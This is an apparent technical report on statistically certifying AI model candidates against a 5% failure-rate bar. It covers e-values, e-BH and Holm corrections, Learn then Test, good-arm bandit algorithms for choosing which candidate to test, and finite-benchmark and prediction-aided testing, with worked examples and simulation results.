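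| Rank | Evidence | Bonferroni requires | Holm requires | e-Holm requires | e-BH requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 150 | 400 |
| 2 | 160 | 400 | 380 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 130 | 400 | 360 | 150 | 133 |
| 4 | 90 | 400 | 340 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 85 | 400 | 320 | 150 | 80 |
| 6 | 60 | 400 | 300 | 150 | 67 |
| 7 | 30 | 400 | 280 | 150 | 57 |
| 8–20 | 10 | 400 | 260 to 20 | 150 | 50 to 20 |
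| Certified | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The fifth candidate meets its requirement under e-BH and takes the second, third and fourth with it.

The saving is largest when many candidates are good. If ten candidates have evidence of 40 each, all ten pass, whatever the other ten do. That takes 119 clean items per candidate, compared with 193 under Bonferroni. The result can be fragile, though. If one of the ten fails its last item, its evidence falls to about 16. The remaining nine then need 400/9, or about 44, so none of them passes until each has run four more clean items.

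The longer list is more likely to include a bad candidate. Suppose ten candidates are excellent and ten are bad, sitting exactly at the bar. Once the excellent ones have passed, a bad candidate joins the list if its evidence reaches 400/11, or about 36. If the developer tests without limit and stops testing each bad candidate when its evidence reaches that level, each has nearly a 3% chance of joining. With independent tests, at least one of the ten joins about a quarter of the time. The average share of bad candidates on the list is still within the guarantee, but a developer should not release a model based on this list alone.

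### Why e-BH doesn't need independence

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) includes the short proof of e-BH. Suppose the procedure certifies k candidates. Each has evidence e of at least 400/k, so 1/k is at most e/400. A false certificate adds 1/k, and so at most e/400, to the false share. The false share is therefore at most the total evidence of all the bad candidates, divided by 400.

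Each bad candidate's evidence has an expected value of at most 1, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. With m bad candidates, the false discovery rate is at most m/400, which is 5% if all twenty are bad and 2.5% if ten are.

The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has the same form as e-BH but compares the p-value at rank k with k/400, so Wang and Ramdas describe e-BH as the ordinary procedure with 1/e as the p-value. The proof above does not work for p-values in general, because it requires 1/p to have an expected value of at most 1 for a bad candidate. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that expected value is infinite.

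The ordinary procedure therefore needs conditions on how the p-values are related. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) lists independence and positive correlation among the sufficient conditions. Without such a condition, the false discovery rate can grow by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates (*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, 2025). For twenty candidates the factor is about 3, so a 5% rate could become 15%. The p-values for versions of one model that answer the same questions are probably related in a harmless way, but the developer would have trouble proving it.

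Where the conditions hold, p-values require fewer test items than e-values. If ten candidates each pass a fixed test with a p-value of at most 0.025, the ordinary procedure certifies all ten, and each needs 72 clean items instead of the 119 needed with e-values. Most of the extra items are needed to allow stopping at any time. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* also notes that e-BH is conservative in practice, often with a false discovery rate far below the target. A recent refinement, closed e-BH, certifies every candidate that e-BH does and sometimes others.

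### Averages, products and peaks

E-Holm averages the evidence of different candidates. A developer may also want to combine two e-values for the same candidate, perhaps from two teams that tested it. Averaging them is always valid because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, regardless of how they depend on each other.

Multiplying the teams' evidence is not valid in general, although it makes the evidence grow much faster. Suppose the two teams unknowingly used the same 49 items and recorded no failures. Each has evidence of 4.6, and the product is 21, which is enough for a certificate, but only because the developer has counted the same 49 responses twice. If the teams went on sharing items and multiplying their evidence, a candidate with a failure rate of exactly 5% would eventually pass about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging correctly leaves the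 evidence in this example at 4.6.

According to Wang and Ramdas, two e-values can be multiplied if, whatever the value of the first, the second still has an expected value of at most 1 when the candidate misses the bar. Testing on fresh items drawn at random satisfies this condition.

A single candidate keeps its certificate if its evidence reaches 20 and then falls back. A developer with many candidates can't get the same protection by putting each candidate's highest evidence so far into e-BH or an average. Both methods need e-values, and the highest value of an e-process is not an e-value because its expected value is usually above 1.

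Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, constructed a case in which using each candidate's peak evidence breaks the guarantee. Two candidates both miss the bar, and the error level is 0.05. With probability 10%, both candidates' evidence starts at 10; otherwise, both start at 0. At each step, with equal probability, both values halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the reverse. The expected value of each stays at 1 throughout. But the two can reach 20 at different times, and using their peaks treats them as if they had reached it at the same time. In a million simulated runs, the false discovery rate of e-BH was about 5.4% instead of 5%. Averaging the peaks also fails, because the average reaches 20 in every run in which e-BH certifies a candidate.

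Few developers will worry about an excess of 0.4 percentage points. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, Tavyrikov and colleagues found that e-BH with peaks stayed below its target. When the candidates' e-processes are independent, e-BH with peaks keeps its guarantee exactly, and Hartog and Lei prove that e-Holm with peaks nearly does. For two candidates, their bound is 5.5%. They suggest using the peaks in that case, since most such guarantees are loose. But a safety certificate ought to have a proof that covers dependent candidates, and that proof is missing.

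Tavyrikov and colleagues object more to the fact that, without peaks, a developer can lose certificates by collecting more data. With two candidates, e-BH requires evidence of 40 for one certificate or 20 each for both. Suppose the first candidate has evidence of 30 and the second has 15, and after more testing the first falls to 15 and the second rises to 30. Neither passes, although both would have passed if the developer had stopped testing the first at 30.

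Their remedy shrinks each peak to make it a valid e-value again, for example by taking its square root and subtracting 1. With that adjustment, a peak must reach 1,681 to count as 40, which takes 239 clean items instead of 119. Giving each candidate its own stopping point requires fewer items. If the developer stops testing a candidate as soon as its evidence reaches 40, the evidence stays at 40 while testing continues on the others, and e-BH remains valid. The developer must decide to stop before seeing the next result, and each candidate's evidence must remain a fair bet given everything learned from the others.

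### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses these corrections to certify settings of a trained AI model, such as the confidence it needs before it gives an answer. Each setting is a candidate, and the bar is a maximum average loss. The developer lists a finite number of settings, computes a p-value for each from a set of test examples, and applies any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. With probability at least 1 − α, every setting that passes meets the bar, though it is possible that none will pass. (The paper uses α for the bar and δ for the error level.) The method assumes nothing about how the model works, but the test examples must be independent draws from the population in which the developer will use the model.

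Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the candidates have a natural order. Suppose the twenty candidates are one model with twenty strengths of safety filter. The developer can test the strictest filter first, at the full 0.05 level, then the next strictest, also at 0.05, and stop at the first one that does not pass. This method, called fixed-sequence testing, needs no correction for the number of candidates. The developer can make a false certification only if the first bad candidate in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer must choose the order without using the test results, and if a weak candidate comes early in a poorly chosen order, it can block all the good ones after it.

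In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an image classifier with two adjustable thresholds. The first controlled when the classifier rejected an image as unfamiliar, and the second controlled how many possible labels it gave. The bars were 5% for wrongly rejected images and 1% for sets of labels that left out the right one. With about a million pairs of thresholds and an error level of 0.1, Bonferroni would have required p-values of about one in ten million. The researchers instead used a method that passes the error level from each certified pair on to its neighbours. Over repeated random splits of the data, with 8,000 test examples each time, the selected settings missed a bar 10% of the time, exactly the permitted level. The correction for a million candidates therefore wasted almost none of the permitted error, but this depended on neighbouring settings behaving alike, a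 structure that twenty models from different training runs would lack.

Learn then Test also requires the developer to collect all the results before reaching any verdict. *Conformal Calibration* (2025), on AI in wireless networks, notes that this is a burden when each evaluation requires a large simulation or a field trial. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) replaces the fixed-sample p-values with e-processes. In each round, the developer chooses which candidates to test, updates their evidence with the betting formula from the previous section, and applies a correction to the whole list. Testing ends when enough candidates have passed or the budget runs out. To control the family-wise error rate, the method uses the reciprocal of each candidate's peak evidence as a p-value, which Ville's inequality allows. To control the false discovery rate, it applies e-BH to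 the current evidence.

Zecchin and colleagues' main experiment had twenty candidates, all control policies for a simulated running robot. A policy met the bar if its average reward was above 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error level was 0.1. The developer tested one policy per round, for up to 5,000 rounds, usually picking the uncertified policy with the most evidence and otherwise picking one at random. As the researchers made random picks less frequent, the share of good policies certified rose from 32% to 85% under family-wise control, and from 40% to 85% under false discovery control.

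A second experiment certified prompts for Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, against a maximum error rate of 20%. Within 1,000 rounds, the adaptive method found half of the reliable prompts, while testing prompts at random found less than 10%.

These gains come mostly from choosing what to test, the subject of the next section. They also somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because Zecchin and colleagues ran ordinary Learn then Test with p-values computed from the same e-processes, and a method with a fixed sample size can use sharper ones. In the running example, sharper p-values reduce the number of clean items needed from 97 to 59.

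Their definition of the false discovery rate is also stricter than the one e-BH can guarantee. They average the false share only over runs in which at least one candidate passes. If all twenty candidates are truly below the bar, the false share in those runs is always 100%, however rare they are, so no procedure that ever certifies a candidate could meet a 5% limit. e-BH's guarantee also includes the runs in which no candidate passes, and counts their false share as zero.

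### Choosing among certified candidates

Once several candidates have passed, the developer will usually want the best one. Under family-wise control, this choice cannot break the guarantee, because with probability at least 95% there is no bad candidate on the list to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the developer may even choose using the same data that certified the candidates, for example by picking the one with the highest measured usefulness.

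Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, warn that the setting with the lowest measured risk may rank first because of sampling variability. Suppose all twenty candidates have a true failure rate of 2% and each is tested on 200 items. The lowest observed failure rate among them will average 0.43%, less than a quarter of the true rate, by chance alone.

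Certification itself adds to the bias, even if the developer never picks the best candidate. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% passes the 200-item test only if it fails at most 4 items, and the candidates with this true rate that pass have an average observed rate of about 1.4%. Stopping early increases the bias, since every candidate that passes the sequential single-candidate test at item 97 has an observed failure rate of zero.

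A developer who wants to publish a failure rate for the released model therefore cannot rely on the observed rate or on an ordinary 95% upper limit, which is 1.5% after no failures in 200 items. If all twenty candidates have a true rate of 2%, at least one of them will have no failures about 30% of the time, so the limit for the best-looking candidate will be wrong about 30% of the time instead of 5%. The Bonferroni correction also fixes this. If the developer computes each candidate's upper limit at a level of 0.0025, all twenty limits hold together with probability at least 95%, so the winner's limit does too. With no failures in 200 items, the corrected limit is 3.0%.

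The developer can instead test the winner again on new items and report only those results. A second run of 200 items gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with much less testing than rerunning all twenty. The developer has to publish the second result whatever it is, because switching to the runner-up after a disappointing retest brings back the same bias.

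## Choosing which candidate to test next

A developer with twenty candidates and a limited number of test items has to divide the items among the candidates. The simplest plan is to test all twenty in turn. Suppose five candidates fail 1% of the time, the other fifteen fail 8%, and a certificate requires evidence of 400, the Bonferroni limit for twenty candidates. Testing in turn then takes about 7,000 items to certify all five good candidates, and about 5,600 of those go to the fifteen that miss the bar.

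Choosing which candidate to test next is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who plays one machine, or arm, at a time and sees only what that machine pays. Here each arm is a candidate, each play tests that candidate on one item, and the payout is its score on the item. The gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing, but a developer cares only about what they learn from the tests. Researchers call this version of the problem pure exploration.

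### Sorting every candidate or finding good ones

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) introduced the thresholding bandit, in which an algorithm sorts every arm into those above a fixed limit and those below it. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) proposed instead that the algorithm output each arm above the limit as soon as there is enough evidence, then continue with the rest. They had product recommendations and drug trials in mind, where a few satisfactory options now can be worth more than a complete sorting later. A developer with a release date is in a similar position, but one who has to report on all twenty candidates needs the complete sorting.

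Neither goal requires finding the best arm. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (Park, Hwang and Park, 2026) uses e-processes to find the best arm, and its guarantee assumes that one arm is strictly better than all the others. The five good candidates in the example are equally good, so a search for the best of them might never end, but each can clear the bar by itself.

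Bandit papers usually set a minimum average score rather than a maximum failure rate. If a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one 0, a failure rate of p is a mean score of 1 − p, so a failure rate below p0 is a mean score above ξ = 1 − p0. The 5% bar becomes ξ = 0.95. Their error level δ limits the probability of ever outputting a bad arm, so it is a family-wise error level. If at least λ good arms exist, Kano and colleagues also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs at least λ arms and the first λ are all good.

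### Four rules for the next test

Kano and colleagues compare three algorithms that reach verdicts in the same way and differ only in which arm they test next. Each begins by testing every arm once. It then computes, for the arm it is testing, a margin of

√[log(4KN²/δ) / (2N)]

around the average score, where K is the number of arms and N is the number of tests of this arm so far. If the average minus the margin is at least ξ, the algorithm outputs the arm as good. If the average plus the margin is below ξ, it discards the arm as bad. Testing ends when no arm is left. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is wide enough to cover all arms at all sample sizes, so the error guarantee holds whatever the order of testing.

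The first algorithm, APT-G, adapts the method that Locatelli and colleagues designed for thresholding bandits, called APT. It tests the arm with the smallest value of

√N × |average − ξ|,

which is the arm whose verdict is least settled. LUCB-G tests the arm with the highest average plus margin, so it favours arms that have done well or that it has seldom tested. HDoC, the algorithm Kano and colleagues propose, works like LUCB-G but adds a smaller bonus to the average,

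√[log(t) / (2N)],

where t is the total number of tests so far. This bonus doesn't depend on δ, so a stricter error level doesn't make HDoC spread its tests more widely.

*An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (Jourdan and Réda, 2023) introduces a fourth algorithm, APGAI. APGAI tests the arm with the largest value of √N × (average − ξ), the arm with the strongest evidence of being good.

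The table applies the four rules to three candidates with different records, for a 5% bar and an error level of 0.05.

| Record so far | APT-G (tests the lowest) | LUCB-G (tests the highest) | HDoC (tests the highest) | APGAI (tests the highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 items | 0.40 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| No failures in 25 items | 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 failures in 50 items | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.17 | −0.07 |

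APT-G tests the candidate with 3 failures because its observed rate of 6% is close to the bar. LUCB-G and HDoC test the one with no failures, which might be the best of the three. APGAI stays with the candidate that has 1 failure in 100 items and is nearest to a certificate. Kano and colleagues call this choice the exploration-exploitation dilemma of confidence. Staying with the leader certifies it sooner, but another candidate might have been easier to certify.

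APGAI looks for one good arm and always has a provisional answer. If any arm's average is above ξ, the answer is the arm APGAI will test next. Otherwise, the answer is that no arm is good, and APGAI next tests the arm that is least clearly bad. Jourdan and Réda prove that the probability of a wrong provisional answer falls exponentially with the number of tests. They call this an anytime guarantee, but it is weaker than an anytime-valid one because it applies at any number of tests fixed in advance, not at a moment the developer picks after seeing the results. The rate of decline also depends on how far the true means are from ξ, which is unknown.

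For a certificate, Jourdan and Réda add a stopping rule. Testing stops with a positive answer when the leading arm's √N × (average − ξ) reaches a limit, and with the answer "none" when every arm's value is at or below minus that limit. For scores that vary no more than a normal distribution with variance 1, the square of the limit is about x + log x, where

x = 2 log(K/δ) + 4 log(4 + log t) + 1/2.

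With this rule the final answer is wrong with probability at most δ, whichever arms the algorithm chose to test.

### How many tests are unavoidable

Kano and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm with their guarantee. Rank the arms from best to worst, let μᵢ be the true mean of the arm at rank i, and let m be the number of good arms. Finding λ good arms takes, on average, at least

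Σ log(1/(2δ)) / d(μᵢ, ξ) − m / d(μ_λ, ξ)

tests, where the sum runs over the λ best arms and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that gives the cost of a single certificate.

The proof compares the original problem with one in which a single good arm's mean is lowered to just below ξ and the other arms are unchanged. An algorithm that usually outputs this arm in the original problem must output it with probability at most δ in the altered one. It therefore has to collect enough results from that arm to distinguish the two problems, and d measures how much each result contributes. The second term of the bound doesn't depend on δ, so it matters less as δ shrinks.

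For the five good candidates in the example, with δ = 0.05, the first term is about 465 and the second about 202, so the bound is only 263 items in total. No known method needs close to this few. The bound is most informative for very small δ, and it leaves out the items needed to test the bad candidates and to correct for testing twenty candidates.

HDoC's upper bound shows where the other tests go. Write Δ for an arm's distance from ξ. As δ shrinks, each of the λ good arms costs about log(1/δ)/(2Δ²) tests. Each remaining arm costs an amount that grows only with log log(1/δ), plus a part that doesn't depend on δ. In total, HDoC needs at most on the order of

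[λ log(1/δ) + (K − λ) log log(1/δ) + K log(K/Δ)] / Δ²

tests, where Δ is now the smallest distance in the problem. This includes the distance of each arm from ξ and half the difference between any two neighbours in the ranking. An algorithm that sorts every arm needs on the order of K log(1/δ)/Δ² tests.

HDoC needs few tests on bad arms because it doesn't have to prove them bad before it finds the good ones. It tests a bad arm only until the arm falls clearly behind the good ones, so the number of tests depends on the distance between them, not on the bad arm's distance from ξ. The bound breaks down when the arm at rank λ ties with the next one, as happens when a developer wants just one of five equally good candidates. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm should then pick one of the tied arms and stay with it, but that doing so risks overlooking a better one.

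The two bounds also differ widely when failures are rare, because the upper bound has 2Δ² where the lower one has d. These quantities are nearly equal when ξ is near 0.5, but for a mean of 0.99 and ξ = 0.95, 2Δ² is 0.0032 and d is 0.0247, almost eight times larger. The margin therefore wastes many test items for a 5% bar. Among twenty candidates, one with a 1% failure rate needs about 7,900 items to be certified under Kano and colleagues' rule and about 4,000 under Jourdan and Réda's. With bets on a 2% failure rate and an evidence limit of 400, it needs about 277.

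### What the simulations found

In one of Kano and colleagues' simulations, ten arms had means from 0.1 to 0.9, the limit was 0.5 and δ was 0.05. Averaged over 1,000 runs, HDoC found its first good arm after 114 tests, LUCB-G after 134 and APT-G after 6,068. HDoC had found all three arms with a mean of 0.9 after 187 tests, the arm at 0.65 after 779 and the arm at 0.55 after 5,629. It took 10,264 tests to sort all ten arms, and about 9,000 of those went to the two at 0.45 and 0.55. Reducing δ to a tenth of its value raised the total by only 12%.

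APT-G does badly here because it keeps testing the arms closest to the limit, which are the hardest to judge. In a simulated trial of seven doses of an arthritis drug, one dose had a mean effect exactly at the limit. APT-G used almost all of its 100,000 tests on that dose and found no good doses. HDoC found its first good dose after 112 tests on average and a second after 268.

HDoC's smaller bonus also has a drawback. In a simulation with three good arms at 0.55 and seven bad ones at 0.45, HDoC found the first good arm after about 7,100 tests, compared with 10,300 for LUCB-G. But it took slightly longer than LUCB-G to find the third, and the number of tests varied about three times as much from run to run. HDoC can leave a good arm under-tested for a long time if its early results are unlucky.

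Cho, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration*, replace the margin with the betting e-processes described earlier. They run two on each arm, one to prove it good and one to prove it bad. The next bet is always on the arm's average score so far. To choose which arm to test next, they adapt a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, which adds a bonus to an arm's average only if that arm has had less than an equal share of the tests. The table gives their average numbers of tests over 200 runs on twenty arms with pass/fail scores. Two of the arms are good, and all means are within 0.1 of the limit of 0.5.

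| Method | First good arm | Both good arms | All twenty sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that knows the true means | 317 | 1,679 | 16,870 |
| Cho and colleagues | 1,086 | 3,481 | 22,417 |
| HDoC | 2,606 | 9,264 | 57,720 |
| LUCB-G | 3,551 | 11,373 | 57,865 |
| APT-G | 51,587 | 57,016 | 57,865 |

HDoC, LUCB-G and APT-G test arms in different orders but take almost the same time to sort all twenty, because they share a rule for verdicts and every arm must get one. The order does change the time to find the first good arm, by a factor of twenty. Better evidence shortens both times. Across the simulations with pass/fail scores, Cho and colleagues needed 56% to 67% fewer tests than the best of the three older methods. They claim a reduction of at least 60%, but two of their own results fall short of that. With scores that varied less, the reduction was about three quarters.

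None of the methods mislabelled a candidate in any run, though δ allowed an error in 5% of runs, so even the betting version is cautious. Some of this caution is unnecessary. Cho and colleagues run two tests on each candidate, so they require evidence of 2K/δ, or 800 for twenty candidates. But a candidate either meets the bar or misses it, so only one of the two verdicts can be wrong, and K/δ, or 400, is enough. Requiring 800 adds about 12% to the number of items.

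Their bets also need care when failures are rare. A candidate with no failures so far has an average score of 1, and a bet on that average stakes nearly everything on the next response being harmless. Cho and colleagues cap the stake with a constant b, so a first failure multiplies the evidence by 1 − b. With b = 0.99, the evidence falls to a hundredth of its value, and a candidate with a 1% failure rate needs almost 190 more items on average to recover. With b = 0.6, the failure multiplies the evidence by 0.4, the same as in a bet on a 2% failure rate.

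### Why the order of testing doesn't affect the guarantee

A developer doesn't have to use any of these algorithms as published. In *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) divide the procedure into two parts. The exploration part chooses what to test next and can use earlier results from any candidate. The evidence part keeps one e-process per candidate, updates it whenever that candidate is tested, and applies e-BH to the whole list. They prove that the false discovery rate stays within its limit for every exploration rule and every stopping rule.

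In betting terms, each candidate is a separate game, and the developer chooses which one to play next. If a candidate misses the bar, a bet on its next item has no expected profit, whatever has happened before, and the money in the other games doesn't change. Switching among such games in any order can't create an expected profit, so each candidate's evidence is still an e-process. The family-wise guarantee also holds, because the Bonferroni limit of 400 requires only a valid e-process for each candidate.

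The developer can therefore change the exploration rule partway through, follow a hunch, or test several candidates at once, as Xu and colleagues explicitly allow. A poor choice wastes test items but doesn't raise the chance of a false certificate above the permitted error level.

Adaptive testing makes the results of different candidates depend on each other, so a developer using ordinary p-values must run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a stricter level. Xu and colleagues calculate how strict that level must be. For twenty candidates and a target false discovery rate of 5%, it is about 1.4%. In their simulations with normally distributed scores, testing with e-values found the good arms about as quickly as testing with corrected p-values, and sometimes more quickly.

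Xu and colleagues assume by default that each arm's scores are independent draws from one distribution, but their proof also works under a weaker condition. In terms of failure rates, a candidate that misses the bar must have at least a 5% chance of failing the next item, given everything the developer has seen so far. Drawing a fresh prompt at random for each test satisfies this. The developer must choose the candidate before seeing the response, so they cannot run all twenty on a batch and then decide which candidates' results to count. They also cannot look ahead in the list of prompts and save the mild ones for a favourite.

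The guarantee also doesn't cover the observed failure rates. Xu and colleagues note that adaptive testing biases ordinary averages, even when the total number of tests is fixed. A candidate that has bad luck early on gets few further items, so its observed failure rate tends to stay too high. For instance, if a candidate with a true failure rate of 8% is dropped at its first failure, its observed rate will average about 22%.

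### The cost of each goal in the running example

With bets on 2%, each good candidate gains 0.0216 in log evidence per item, so it needs about 277 items. The five good candidates together need about 1,400.

To prove that a candidate misses the bar, the developer uses the mirror e-process, here with bets on 8%. If the true rate is 8%, the average gain is only 0.0081 per item, so the proof takes about 742 items, or about 11,100 for all fifteen failing candidates. Sorting all twenty candidates therefore takes about 12,500 items, and only 11% of those go to proving that the good ones pass. A developer who only wants a candidate to release can skip the other 89%, which go to proving that the rest fail.

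The developer doesn't know in advance which five are good, and finding out takes testing. A simple rule is to always test the uncertified candidate with the most evidence, betting on a 2% failure rate, much as Zecchin and colleagues mostly did in their experiments. Each failure multiplies a candidate's evidence by 0.4, so a candidate with an 8% failure rate soon falls behind and gets only about 25 items on average. The fifteen candidates that don't meet the bar then use fewer than 400 items in total, and the developer has all five certificates after about 1,800 items, compared with 7,000 when testing the candidates in turn.

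This rule can still waste items on a mediocre candidate. At a true rate of about 3.3%, evidence from bets on 2% tends neither to grow nor to shrink, so the candidate can lead for a long time without passing. APGAI is similarly greedy. Jourdan and Réda found that it occasionally took very long when the good arms differed in quality, and that forcing some tests of the other arms fixed this. Being greedy helped when the good arms were equally good. In simulations with 100 arms, APGAI took about as long to find one good arm however many there were, while HDoC and LUCB-G became slower as good arms were added because they gave each one a share of the tests.

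### Candidates near the bar

The example is easy because no candidate is close to 5%. Near the bar, the number of items needed for a verdict is roughly

2 × p0 × (1 − p0) × log 400 / (distance from the bar)²,

even with the best possible bet. One candidate at 4% needs about 5,300 items and one at 6% about 6,000. Adding these two to the list would nearly double the cost of sorting it. A single candidate at 4.9% would need about 565,000 items, some 45 times the cost of sorting the original twenty.

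Few developers need to know whether a candidate's failure rate is 4.9% or 5.1%. They can choose a range of rates, called an indifference margin, within which either outcome is acceptable. Jourdan and Réda describe an algorithm by Tabata and colleagues (2020) that must return "yes" if some arm is above an upper limit and "no" if every arm is below a lower one. In between, either answer is correct. For a safety bar, the whole margin should lie below the bar. Certifying a candidate with a failure rate above 5% still counts as an error, and the developer chooses a lower rate, such as 2%, at which a candidate is good enough that failing to certify it would matter.

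With bets on 2%, the developer can apply this margin by certifying a candidate at 400 and dropping it at Wald's lower limit of 1/20. This rule drops a candidate at 2% at most 5% of the time, and one at 1% less than 0.2% of the time. It drops a candidate at 8% after about 75 items, while proving that the candidate misses the bar would take 742. The developer can finish all twenty candidates in about 2,500 items instead of 12,500.

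The margin also limits how much testing candidates near the bar need. Whatever its true rate, a candidate is certified or dropped after at most about 800 items on average. However, the developer will drop most candidates that meet the bar only narrowly, including more than nine in ten of those with a true rate of 4%. If most candidates are likely to have true rates between 3% and 5%, the developer will need a narrower margin and a much larger budget.

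## Saving tests with predicted scores and chosen questions

The tests so far draw items from a pool too large to run out. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred items, and a developer may just want to know whether a candidate model would fail fewer than 5% of them. The developer could answer this exactly by running every item, but can often answer it sooner by drawing items in random order without repeats (sampling without replacement).

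### Testing on a finite benchmark

Suppose the benchmark has 500 items, so a candidate misses the 5% bar if it would fail at least 25. Consider a candidate that would fail exactly 25. After 100 harmless responses, all 25 failures must be among the other 400 items, which therefore have a failure rate of 6.25%. In general, after t of the N items and f failures, a candidate exactly at the bar has a failure rate on the remaining items of

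m = (N × p0 − f) / (N − t).

Each harmless response raises m and each failure lowers it.

In the betting test, the developer replaces the fixed 5% with m. A bet on a 2% failure rate then multiplies the evidence by 0.98/(1 − m) after a harmless response and by 0.02/m after a failure. These factors are 1.032 and 0.4 on the first item, as before, and 1.045 and 0.32 after 100 harmless responses. A candidate that misses the bar has a failure rate of at least m on the remaining items, so the bet does not increase its evidence on average. If m falls below 2%, the developer has to bet on a lower rate. The developer can therefore still certify at the 0.05 level when the evidence reaches 20.

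With 500 items, a candidate with no failures passes at item 84 instead of 97, and one with four failures passes at item 191 instead of 219. With 10,000 items, a candidate with no failures passes only one item earlier.

Candidates near the bar benefit more. With a large pool, a candidate with a true rate of 4% needs about 2,660 items on average, even with the best bet. On this benchmark it needs at most 500, and the answer becomes certain at the 25th failure or the 476th harmless response.

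The certificate covers only these 500 items, because the only randomness in the argument is the order in which the developer asks them. A candidate that fails 24 of them has a failure rate of 4.8% and certainly meets the bar on this benchmark. But if the 500 items were a random sample from a larger pool, a candidate with a true failure rate of 5% on that pool would fail 24 or fewer about 47% of the time. If the candidate answers the same item differently each time, the certificate covers only one response to each item.

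### Predicting scores from earlier models

If earlier models have taken the same benchmark, their results help predict which questions a new model will get wrong. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, represent each model and each question by a list of 100 numbers. To predict a score, they multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and convert the sum to a probability. They learn the questions' lists from older models and keep them fixed, then fit the new model's list to its answers so far.

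A certificate based directly on such predictions would be only as good as the predictions. The remedy is to correct them with each real result. Let q be the probability with which the developer chose the item, and X its score, with 1 for a failure. The estimate of the failure rate from that one item is

average prediction over all N items + (X − prediction for this item) / (N × q).

The table shows a benchmark of four items. The average prediction is 25%, but the candidate would fail two of the four, so its true rate is 50%.

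| Item | Predicted chance of failure | Chance of being asked | Actual score | Estimate if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Weighting each estimate by the chance of asking that item gives 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.5, the true rate. In general, an item with probability q of being asked contributes its prediction error divided by Nq when it is asked, so q cancels in the expected value, and the expected correction is the average prediction error over the whole benchmark. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as every item has some chance of being asked and the developer fixes the predictions and chances before seeing the response.

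The betting test needs only a quantity whose expected value is the true rate, so the estimate can take the place of the score. The drawback is that the estimate can swing widely. Item C gives an estimate of 125%, and the developer must keep bets small enough that no such swing can make the evidence negative. Hsu and Shekhar, who take the estimate from Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), work out a safe limit. For a 5% bar on failures, the size of the bet λ can be at most

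1 / (0.95 + 1/(N × h)),

where h is the smallest chance that any item has of being asked next. If all items have equal chances, the limit is 0.51. If one item has only a tenth of an equal share, it drops to 0.09. The bet on a 2% failure rate in the running example has a size of 0.63, so it would be too large in either case.

### Why random questions are hard to beat

Hsu and Shekhar compare this betting method with a second one, called reverse information projection. The developer finds the set of item-by-item failure probabilities that averages 5% and is closest to the predictions. After each result, the developer multiplies the evidence by the result's probability under the predictions, divided by its probability under that closest set. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid method makes the evidence grow faster for a given way of choosing questions. If they are wrong, the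 expected growth per item falls by up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. Betting is less sensitive to wrong predictions because they make its estimate noisier but don't bias it.

Both methods let the developer choose some items more often than others. The developer could, for example, ask mostly the items whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Suppose a tenth of the items produce a failure 20% of the time and the rest never do, for an overall failure rate of 2%, and the predictions match these rates. The table gives the average number of items needed to certify the candidate against the 5% bar, calculated from the expected growth of the evidence. The last row instead assumes that 2% of the items always produce a failure and that the developer has predicted exactly which ones.

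| Predictions | Choice of questions | Betting | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal chances | 247 | 247 |
| Right about the risky tenth | Equal chances | 238 | 160 |
| Right about the risky tenth | Half of them aimed at the risky tenth | 301 | 202 |
| Perfect | Equal chances | 196 | 98 |

Aiming half the questions at the risky items cuts the variance of the individual estimates by more than 80%, but certification takes longer with either method. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the developer has to rule out failures among the supposedly safe items, and it now checks those items half as often. Even with perfect predictions, certification takes at least as many questions as the ordinary test needs for a candidate that happens to have no failures.

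Hsu and Shekhar found a similar pattern in simulations with 500 questions, although they were aiming for a narrow confidence sequence rather than a certificate. They tried four ways of choosing questions. One sets each question's chance of being chosen so that evidence grows as fast as possible against whichever end of the current interval is harder to rule out. Another gives every question an equal chance. The other two mix these with questions that improve the predictions, one on a fixed schedule and the other according to the results so far.

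When the researchers supplied the true probabilities, projection usually needed fewer questions than betting. Betting did much worse with the growth-seeking choice than with equal chances. The researchers then used learned predictions and simulated five kinds of new model, with average scores from 16% to 94%. No single way of choosing questions was best for all five. Betting with equal chances was competitive for each of them, and it requires much less computation than projection.

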